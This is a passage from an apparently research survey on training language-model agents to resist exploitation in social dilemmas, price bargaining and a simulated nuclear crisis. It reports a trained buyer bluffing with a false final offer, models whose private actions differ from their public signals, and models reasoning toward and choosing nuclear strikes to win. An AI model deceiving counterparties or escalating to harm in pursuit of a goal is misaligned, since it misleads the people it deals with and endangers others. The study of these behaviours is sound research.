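A₁(t) is the ordinary self-interested part. S(t) records how well the game has gone for the agent so far, and the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less. A₂(t) measures whether the current move helps or hurts the other player. The constant β sets the strength of the added term, and at β = 0 only ordinary training remains. The sign of the added term depends on the product of A₂(t) and S(t):

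| | The move helps the other player | The move hurts the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

A simplified example shows how this leads to punishment and then forgiveness. Take γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the values Piche and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that defecting gives the agent an advantage of 1 and the other player −3, while cooperating gives the agent −1 and the other player 3. The other player has just exploited the agent, whose advantage in that round was −3. S is now 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so the credit for defecting is

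1 + 0.45 × (−3) × (−2.7) ≈ 4.6

and the credit for cooperating is about −4.6. The agent learns to punish.

Now suppose the other player goes back to cooperating while the agent is still punishing it, which gives the agent an advantage of 4. S becomes 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × (−3) = 1.17. The credit for cooperating is now

−1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.17 ≈ 0.6

and the credit for defecting is about −0.6, so the agent learns to forgive. With β = 0, defecting would have earned a credit of 1 both times.

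Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the other player tries to maximise its own reward and takes an action more often the more that action is worth to it. An agent can then influence the other player by changing what that player's actions lead to. They prove that LOLA, the method from the Chicken experiments, can be written in a similar form, but Advantage Alignment doesn't have to simulate the other player's next learning step. It needs access to the other player's rewards during training, though the finished agent can play without them.

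A committed opponent violates the second assumption. This does little harm in Trust-and-Split, because the agent loses nothing by punishing. Against an opponent that always asks for ten coins, an agent that also asks for ten averages 27.5 points a round, while an honest cooperator averages 25. In Chicken, however, punishing a driver who won't swerve means crashing, and an agent that learned to punish in Trust-and-Split never had to decide whether punishing was worth a loss to itself.

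### Scores against greedy and cooperative opponents

The table gives the average points per round for the cooperators, the greedy agents, and the Qwen agents trained with Advantage Alignment. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents are hand-coded.

| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 and 50.6 | 68.3 and 141.7 |
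| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 and 37.1 | 134.0 and 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 and 30.0 | 82.0 and 86.5 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost very little against greedy agents. One generous opening round could explain most of the gap in Trust-and-Split. An agent that cooperates honestly in the first of ten rounds and asks for everything afterwards would average 27.25 points, while its greedy opponent would average 30.0. In one game the researchers show, the agent punished an opponent for grabbing coins despite holding the worse hand, then went back to cooperating once the opponent did.

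The agents cooperated less with opponents that never punished them and took more than half of the points from unconditional cooperators in both games.

Piche and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-OSS-120B with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent as the target. They trained a new model to earn as much as it could against this agent. On average over eight seeds, the new model found no way to exploit the agent and ended up cooperating. This would make sense if the agent punishes opponents that ask for too much, because cooperation then earns the most. Lying about hands should also earn less, since the game reveals hands and requests after each round and the agent can retaliate in the next. A more thorough search might still find an exploit, and the researchers offer no worst-case guarantee.

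Smaller networks can also lead their opponents to cooperate. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that predicts how the other player will respond to each of its moves. It learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one, and switches between them depending on how cooperative the other player has been. With its weights frozen, the agent led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have learned to defect. Unlike Advantage Alignment, it doesn't need to see the other player's rewards during training.

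Commons Harvest, a richer game from Melting Pot, also provides some evidence. Players share an orchard where apples stop growing back in any patch that is picked bare. Duque and colleagues placed five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent with two bots that exploit others' restraint. The agent scored 1.63, where an exploiter agent scores 1. It was the best of ten trained agents, so its score may overstate how well the method usually performs.

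### Where the method failed

Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, which the averages don't show. If those two agents earned 27.5 points when paired with themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46, which is close to full cooperation. Including the two failed runs also makes the method look better at resisting greed, because a greedy agent doesn't get exploited by another greedy agent. A developer who checked only whether aggressive opponents could exploit an agent would have approved the two that had stopped cooperating.

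Piche and colleagues report that the failures began when the probabilities the model used to write its moves drifted away from those used in training, which led to bad updates and then to garbled output. Recovery may also be hard because, as Duque and colleagues prove, the added term vanishes when both players are at an equilibrium, and mutual greed is an equilibrium of these games. Once a run settles there, the method does nothing to move it away.

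The researchers also trained a model from a second family, Olmo3 7B Instruct, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, but all three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with malformed output. Different settings might have worked, but so far the method has succeeded only with Qwen-2.5.

The researchers also used a different β in each game: 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Each was the smallest value that reliably kept agents from learning to be greedy. If β is too large, agents can raise the added term by doing worse themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In a game where clashes are damaging, such an agent could badly hurt itself to keep punishing another player.

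Telling untrained models to play tit-for-tat also didn't work well. They did it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but didn't cooperate reliably in either bargaining game.

### Past opponents alone did not prevent greed

During training, the Advantage Alignment agents sometimes played older copies of themselves stored in a buffer. This gave them a wider range of opponents, which might account for most of the method's effect. To test this, Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and trained three agents for each version. The table shows the average points these agents earned in self-play.

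| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| No comparison of games with the same deal | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

Every run with the buffer but without the alignment term became greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents earned exactly what two constant defectors would. Playing against past copies makes the opponents more varied, but an agent still gets more coins by asking for more whenever the copy's request is already fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* did produce cooperation by training agents against a mixed pool, but those agents learned to adapt during a game and so could influence one another.

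The buffer did help when combined with the alignment term. Without the buffer, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to greedy scores, though removing it made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. An agent's past copies may include greedy ones from earlier in training, so even the full method doesn't test whether an agent can learn resistance from accommodating partners alone.

Comparing games with the same deal cancels out the luck of the hands. Without this comparison, learning in Trust-and-Split stalled near the untrained model's score of 26.96. Two greedy agents score almost the same, 27.5, but an untrained model that plays badly behaves quite differently from one that has learned to take everything.

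### Training against adversaries directly

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, put adversaries into the training itself. Their method, SEPO, aims to maximise

u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx

The agent's average payoff against a pool of training opponents, most of them cooperative, is u. Exploitability, e, is how much more a separate pool of adversarial opponents earns than the agent does. The other two terms penalise harmful collusion, c, and harm to others, x. The λ values set the size of each penalty.

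Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, went through two stages of training. They first imitated scripted examples of good play (supervised fine-tuning), then trained by reinforcement learning with the SEPO score. The table gives exploitability at each stage, where lower is better.

| Game | Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
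| Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Negotiation, several issues | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
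| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

(A separate table in the paper gives Gemma's Prisoner's Dilemma figures as 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703.)

Arumugam and colleagues write that fine-tuning made the models easier to exploit in every game. Their figures show this in only five of ten rows, though these include all four negotiation rows. Many of the negotiation examples showed fair splits or concessions, and the researchers think the models learned to be too accommodating. This is a small warning for restraint training, because examples of reasonable bargaining can teach a model to give way to an unreasonable opponent.

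SEPO left the models less exploitable than they originally were in five rows and more exploitable in four: Qwen in the auction, Gemma in the one-issue negotiation, and both models in the multi-issue negotiation, though Gemma's increase there was slight. Qwen's exploitability of zero in poker comes from a version saved at step 75. By the end of training it had risen to 0.847, higher than before any training.

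It is hard to tell how much the exploitability penalty contributed. The researchers explain that a penalty common to all the games being compared has no effect, since training uses only the differences between them. They say they therefore calculate the penalty separately for each game, but the printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from all of them. They also didn't train a version without the penalties for comparison. The test opponents came from the same pools as the adversaries in training, so a zero doesn't show that a model can resist a new kind of bully.

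The one-issue negotiation comes closest to a test against committed opponents. It is a Nash demand game over ten points, so incompatible demands leave both players with nothing. One adversary always demands 7 and the other always demands 8. A deal with the first gives the agent at most 3 points, at least 4 fewer than the adversary gets. The agent can therefore reach zero exploitability only by never making a deal with either.

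Arumugam and colleagues say the original Gemma model did well by demanding whatever its opponent's last demand left over. That is the best response to a fixed demand, but it would put the model 4 points behind one adversary and 6 behind the other, which doesn't fit its score of zero. Qwen's zero after SEPO likewise implies that it refused every deal with these adversaries. Refusing would give up 3 points a round against the first adversary and 2 against the second, with no chance of a better offer later.

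## Bargaining agents trained on self-play, then faced with a harder bargainer

In Trust-and-Split, an agent that accepts a poor share still gets some coins, so it is hard to say when it has given in. This is clearer in price bargaining, where each side has a limit beyond which it would be better off walking away, and an agent that accepts a deal beyond its limit has given in. Researchers have trained bargaining agents with one kind of partner and then tested them with tougher ones. How the agents coped depended heavily on whether their training partner ever refused a deal and on the reward they received for walking away.

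### How an agreeable partner produced an uncompromising agent

In Deal or No Deal, two players chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A 2017 method trains agents for this game in two stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate people's conversations. Then one copy of the network stays frozen as a simulated user, while another plays against it and learns to score as many points as it can.

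Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, explained why these agents never learn to compromise. Nearly 80 percent of the human conversations end in agreement, so a model that imitates them will agree to almost anything. In one game, the trained agent asked for the hat and all three balls, worth 8 points to it. The simulated user answered "deal", even though this left it with only two books, which were worth nothing to it. An agent with such a partner learns to demand more and more, just as an agent whose partner always swerves in Chicken learns to go straight.

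The researchers tried two remedies. One was to change the reward. A "selfish" agent received its own points, while a "fair" agent received

own points − 0.75 × (difference between the two players' points)

The other remedy was to replace the frozen imitator with a selfish or fair agent that had already finished training. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as no deal, so an agent with a stubborn partner could now end up with nothing by refusing to compromise. The two remedies together gave six agents. Each agent had about 100 conversations with people and 388 with each of the other agents. The last two columns of the table show how each one did against the selfish agent from the original method, the hardest bargainer available.

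| Reward | Training partner | Talks with people that failed | Own points against the hard bargainer | Hard bargainer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator (original method) | 19.8% | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 2.20 | 3.56 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.68 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.2% | 4.72 | 8.67 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 4.64 | 7.64 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 4.63 | 5.48 |

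The original agent did badly against a copy of itself because neither would compromise. Chawla and colleagues favour the selfish agent that trained with a selfish partner. It learned to make concessions because it had lost deals in training by being stubborn, and it often found splits that suited both sides.

The fair agents are more relevant to restraint. The one trained with the agreeable imitator reached a deal with the hard bargainer about 99 percent of the time, but scored little more than half as many points as its opponent. The one trained with a selfish partner reached a deal only about 77 percent of the time. The missed deals barely lowered its average score, but they cut the hard bargainer's from 8.67 to 5.48. A fair agent earned 6.23 points against the same opponent, so greed no longer earned more than fairness. This is close to conditional resistance, although the agent may just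 have got stuck in some conversations.

The hard bargainer was also the selfish partner this agent had trained with. The effect was weaker against the other two selfish agents, which this agent had never faced. Those two earned 6.91 and 6.72 points, about as much as fair agents did.

Chawla and colleagues also tried to train one agent with varied partners, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They suspect that the conversations were too short for an agent to work out what sort of partner it had. The agents were small recurrent networks, a type that language models have since replaced.

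### Deals that are worse than no deal

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each side had a secret reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the seller's is $60 and the buyer's is $100, any price between the two leaves both better off. At $75, for example, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25. If the buyer's reservation price is only $50, every price makes at least one of them worse off, so the right result is no deal. A loss-making deal is one where a buyer agrees to pay more than its reservation price or a seller agrees to accept less.

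The seller posted a price, and the two sides bargained for up to ten rounds. They could send any messages, but made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers always knew what each side had agreed to. The instructions forbade deals that lost money and told the models to calculate their gain before accepting an offer.

Five models played every combination of buyer and seller, including against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In 5,000 of these, no profitable deal was possible. In those cases, buyers almost never accepted a loss, but some sellers did.

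| Seller | Loss-making deals, average over five buyers | Loss-making deals when the buyer was o3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% |

Each seller met each buyer in 200 of these cases. GPT-4.1 made 23 loss-making deals and Gemini-2.5-Flash made 19, all with o3. A developer who tested them against only the other four buyers would have found no problem. Both models had been given their limits and told to respect them, yet they sometimes sold at a loss when the buyer bargained hard enough.

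o3 was aggressive but not committed. In negotiations that ended in a deal, it closed 47 percent of the remaining distance to its limit each round, which was less than any other buyer but still a lot of movement. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these sellers would do against a buyer that never moved. Loss-making deals also reveal only the most extreme capitulation. A seller that gives up all but a dollar of its possible gain has also caved in, but this measure counts its deal as sound.

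The share of the gain each side captured is more sensitive. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest among buyers, closing 67 percent of the remaining distance per round. It captured 24.3 percent of the available gain in the deals it made, and 11.6 percent when o3 was the seller. o3 conceded most slowly as a buyer and captured 47.2 percent.

As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded quickly yet closed the fewest deals, 86.4 percent of those that were possible, while o3 closed 98 percent. Bergemann and colleagues argue that sellers can infer from a quick concession how much the buyer will pay. That explains the poor prices better than the missing deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash also ended negotiations sooner than the other buyers, so it may have quit when more haggling would have produced an agreement. As a seller, it closed 94.9 percent of possible deals. With only five models, the link between fast concessions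 and lost deals could be specific to Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### Newer models and a hardball counterpart

All five of those models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 1,800 price negotiations each. In 600 of each model's negotiations, no profitable deal was possible. Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal in those cases, and the other 12 models made none.

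This may be due as much to the counterpart as to better models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also made no loss-making deals, although it missed almost half of the profitable ones. A formula set the counterpart's prices, and a language model only put its decisions into words. Unlike o3, the counterpart could not devise an argument to suit a particular seller.

The formula had six settings. In the one called "adversarial", the counterpart bargained hard and sent messages pressing the agent to give in. Most models captured less of the available gain in this setting than in any other. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a counterpart that gives up less leaves less for the agent to win. Zhang and colleagues also compared counterparts whose messages revealed their attitude with matched ones that sent neutral messages. All 13 models did slightly worse with the revealing messages,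 by between 0.9 and 6.3 percent of the available gain, although the extra information should have helped them. The researchers conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

Language models may bargain poorly even when they understand the other side well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models inferred their counterpart's preferences early and accurately, but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A counterpart could exploit this by opening with an extreme demand, without having to commit to it.

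### Imitation taught holding out, and reinforcement learning undid it

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The researchers tested the models at every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, a tougher bargainer that was absent from their training.

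Each cell of the table shows the result against GPT-4.1 first, then the result against o3-mini. The last column covers only cases where no profitable deal was possible.

| Stage | Share of the gain, 8B buyer | Possible deals closed, 14B seller | Loss-making deals, 8B seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4%, 11.2% | 97.3%, 94.5% | 4.00%, 4.00% |
| After imitation | 40.8%, 36.1% | 49.3%, 41.0% | 0.50%, 0.25% |
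| After reinforcement learning | 20.4%, 11.6% | 99.0%, 95.5% | 4.00%, 6.50% |

The models learned through imitation to hold out for good terms, and they continued to do so after the opponent changed. The effect was clearest for the smaller buyer with the lowest budgets, whose share of the gain against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 percent. But the larger seller held out so firmly that it lost more than half of its possible deals.

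Reinforcement learning reversed this. The larger seller again closed nearly every deal, and the smaller seller went back to accepting losses. Against o3-mini, the smaller seller made 26 loss-making deals out of 400, compared with 16 for the untrained model, a difference that could be chance. The larger seller kept its loss-making deals at or below 0.25 percent throughout.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. The model earned points for well-formed commands and consistent offers, plus its share of the gain if it made a deal. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both added zero. The consistency check didn't account for the reservation price, so a model that sold at a loss could receive the same reward as one that refused. Closing a deal could raise the reward but never lower it, so the training favoured closing.

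For the larger seller, closing more deals was the better policy. The imitation-trained sellers captured at most 68 percent of the gain in any price bracket. At that share, closing 49.3 percent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 would yield an average of 34 percent of the available gain. After reinforcement learning, the seller captured 40.2 percent of the gain per deal but closed 99 percent of possible deals, for an average of about 40 percent.

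The smaller buyer's results are harder to explain. After imitation, it closed about 70 percent of its possible deals with GPT-4.1 and captured an average of 40.8 percent of the gain in those it closed, or about 28 percent across all possible deals. After reinforcement learning, it captured only 20.4 percent per closed deal, so its overall average would have fallen even if it had closed every deal. Training lowered the buyer's share of the gain, which the reward was meant to raise. Treating losses and refusals alike can't explain that, so something else must also have gone wrong.

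This is a pilot study with one unseen opponent, but it exposes a risk for commitment restraint. Developers often train models in several stages, so a model could learn from good examples to resist pressure, pass a test against a tough, unfamiliar opponent, and then lose that resistance in a later stage that rewards reaching agreements.

### An agent that learned to make final offers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that did punish losses. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer against a frozen copy of the same model as the seller. The researchers blocked any sale below the seller's cost. If the two sides agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

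(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

with −1 as the lowest possible value. No deal earned 0. A deal above budget therefore earned less than walking away, and merely offering more than the budget ended the game with a reward of −1. The untrained model went over its budget in 10.35 percent of games, and the trained one in 0.1 percent.

In the first 12 of 60 training rounds, the agent learned to open with much lower offers. By round 20 its offers were so low that the seller kept walking away. It then raised them slightly and began to close deals again. After round 30 its opening offers fell again, but it still reached a deal in about 90 percent of the games where one was possible. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion.

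In one example of that persuasion, the agent had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $10, moved to $25, then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted. The ultimatum was false, since the agent could have gone $26 higher within its budget. Nothing stopped the agent from raising its offer, so the ultimatum was not a commitment, but it worked because the seller treated it as one.

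The reward had no term for final offers. The agent learned to make them because they lowered the price and its seller never punished a bluff enough to deter it. An agent that had learned restraint could lose it in the same way if it later trained for profit against sellers that give in to final offers.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, describes a similar shift towards hard openings. As a buyer, a 4-billion-parameter model opened below its target price in 3 percent of negotiations before training and in 78 percent after. Hua and colleagues wanted this change because they had found that even leading models abandon a contested position after little resistance, which they attribute to training that rewards assistants for being agreeable.

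Liu and colleagues also tested their trained buyer against sellers it had not faced before. The table compares its average reward with those of its untrained version and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
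| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer did best in every row, so its skill worked against more than one seller. But it reached agreement less often with the stronger seller (75 percent of the time) than with the ordinary one (92 percent).

The unyielding seller, whose prompt told it to refuse nearly every offer, is the closest thing to a committed opponent in these bargaining experiments. The untrained buyer's average reward of −0.369 against it means that at least 37 percent of the buyer's games ended with a negative reward, because it exceeded its budget or broke the format of the game. GPT-5.4's average of almost exactly zero can't alone show whether it refused firmly or capitulated almost completely, since it would score zero either by walking away every time or by paying its entire budget every time.

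The trained buyer's small positive score shows that this seller sometimes conceded, so it was not fully committed. The buyer had also learned to push because pushing usually worked. Against a seller that could not concede, further pushing would gain nothing and could lose a deal worth accepting.

### Training both sides together

Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent because two models that learn together can develop strange behavior. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *IB-RL* that training against a fixed opponent makes a model overfit to that opponent, a problem they call the static-counterpart mismatch.

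They returned to Deal or No Deal with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one agent against a frozen model of the same kind and another against a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their method, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning, trains two models against each other, with each learning only from its own reward and its own messages. To keep training stable, they sometimes pair a model with an older version of its partner, and they let the two models learn at different speeds.

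The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The two models trained together appear as A and B.

| Agent | Training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Trained against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| Trained together, A | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| Trained together, B | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |

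The agent trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it had never faced, than with its training partner. It did poorly against a copy of itself, as did Chawla and colleagues' selfish agent, probably because an agent trained to win concessions bargains harder than the partner it trained with. Two such agents can each wait for the other to concede.

The agents trained together also did worse with their own copies than with their partners, so they were still overfitted to their partners. But they reached a deal in about 71 percent of the games with their copies.

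They closed more deals without conceding much more in each one. With GLM-5.2, agent A captured 58.7 percent of its maximum possible points per deal, almost the same as the 59.1 percent for the agent trained against DeepSeek. Because it closed more deals, its overall average was higher, 55.6 percent compared with 52.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues ran further comparisons in a telesales task, where an agent calls a simulated customer and asks to add them as a contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The figures below show the percentage of customers who agreed in at least one of three calls.

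| How the sales agent trained | Success |
|---|---|
| Against one frozen DeepSeek customer | 84.6% |
| Against three different frozen customers | 64.2% |
| Together with a learning customer | 89.6% |
| Together, but with a shared reward | 38.0% |

The poor result with three frozen customers suggests that adding a few tough partners to restraint training might not be enough. Wang and colleagues think the lessons from the different customers interfered with one another. The result comes from one task and one mix of customers, and training with a larger pool might turn out differently.

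The shared reward did even more damage because both models settled into patterns that raised their joint score but didn't persuade new customers. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split also learned from a shared reward and did badly against outsiders, though there the outsiders exploited them.

Training together also became unstable when the researchers left out both the older partners and the different learning speeds. The sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 rounds, and its calls became repetitive. Chawla and colleagues found similar instability in 2023. None of the partners in *IB-RL* had committed to a demand, so the high agreement rate doesn't show whether these agents would resist or accept an ultimatum.

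### Why no single policy is best against everyone

Better training can't remove the problem entirely, because in a single negotiation no policy is the best response to every opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this both for haggling over a price and for trading resources.

The reason is the same as in Melting Pot, where bots that opened alike required opposite replies. Suppose two players are dividing 10 points, and your opponent opens by demanding 7. A committed opponent will never accept less, while a bluffer will settle for an even split if you refuse once.

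| Your reply | Committed opponent | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 |

If b is the chance that you face a bluffer, refusing earns 5b on average, which is more than 3 when b is above 60 percent. The right policy therefore depends on how common bluffers are, which an agent trained only with accommodating partners has no information about.

The theorem also shows that if an agent can send N different messages, then whatever its policy, some opponent will limit it to at most 1/N of what it could have earned. For example, an opponent might give a good deal only to an agent that says a particular phrase. Under any policy, at least one of the N messages has a probability of 1/N or less, and that message could be the phrase. N is enormous in ordinary language, so no policy can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of what the agent could have earned. Real opponents are seldom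 so arbitrary, so this part of the result is little help in predicting how well a sensible policy would do in practice.

The researchers also tested seven prompts for a bargaining model, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational", and none did best against all the others. Telling a model to learn from experience mostly didn't help either. When two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargained 20 times in a row with access to their past games, the first player mostly did no better in the last five games than in the first five.

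Their solution is to have a second model predict the opponent's behaviour from past games. The agent drafts several replies, simulates how the rest of the negotiation would go after each one, and sends the best. This improved results over repeated negotiations. The method imitates smooth fictitious play, a classic learning rule in which a player nearly always chooses the best response to its opponent's average past behaviour.

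That rule guarantees that an agent's average regret shrinks to zero over enough games. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. But this comparison ignores how the opponent would have reacted to a different strategy. In Chicken, an agent that learns to swerve for a driver who always goes straight has almost no regret, even if the driver goes straight only because it has learned that the agent swerves, and would have backed down otherwise.

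## A simulated nuclear crisis: one model's restraint with and without a deadline

The bargaining experiments ended in a deal or a refusal, but in a simulated nuclear crisis, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back under pressure for most of the game and then attacked. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the simulation and describes it in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won most games when there was one.

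### The rules

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then decided what to do. It publicly signaled what it intended and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. Each could see the other's signals and actions from the last five turns, so reputations could form.

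The models chose from a ladder of 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models never saw. These ten matter most here:

| Number | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
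| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | Targeting the opponent's forces and demanding withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
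| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparing a strategic strike and offering a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attacking the capital and population centres |

Another eight options, numbered from −5 to −95, are concessions that range from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.

The side that chooses the higher option gains territory, and a bigger gap brings a bigger gain. A lead of 5 points wins outright. A side that holds back while the other escalates therefore loses territory automatically. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the game ends in mutual destruction only if both choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn. Aggression carries a much smaller penalty than in Chicken, and Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

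The simulation also includes accidents. Whenever a model chooses nuclear signalling or anything higher, there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation moves its action one to three rungs up the ladder. The opponent sees only the higher action.

### Patience that opponents exploited

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 played four of them against other models and lost all four, three to Claude and one to Gemini. Its actions in these open-ended games averaged 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. An action near 80 is still a full-scale assault, so GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear weapons more than it avoided force.

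Over the whole tournament, Payne counted 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") from GPT-5.2 and only 34 from Claude. Commitment restraint would have meant making fewer threats, but GPT-5.2 made them freely and held back from carrying them out. The game did not bind it to carry them out, whereas the contracts in GT-HARMBENCH are binding.

One open-ended game against Claude shows how this restraint failed. By turn 13, Claude had escalated to limited nuclear use, while GPT-5.2 was still at nuclear signalling and warning of "appropriate measures". Claude wrote in its private reasoning that this was "the decisive moment to break their resolve", and it went on to win. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, Payne (2026) explains that opponents learned to trust GPT-5.2's passivity and could safely escalate further than it would. GPT-5.2 sometimes identified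 the problem. In another game, it wrote that Claude might be "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it stayed restrained.

GPT-5.2 also expected its opponents to escalate less than they did. Across the tournament, its forecasts of their next action were 43 points too low on average, and 11 percent were at least 200 points too low. A player that expects little escalation has less reason to escalate, so some of GPT-5.2's restraint may have come from bad forecasts. An agent trained only with patient partners could easily learn the same mistake.

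GPT-5.2 remained restrained when its opponent was equally patient. When it played a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and the final lead was only 0.48 points. In each of the other 20 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Testing GPT-5.2 only in self-play would therefore have given no warning of how it would fare against Claude.

### What changed with a deadline

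In the other twelve games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 played eight of these games and won six.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest action in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
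| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |

The averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed, so the deadline scenarios did not make every model more aggressive. GPT-5.2 went from being much less aggressive than the others to about as aggressive as they were.

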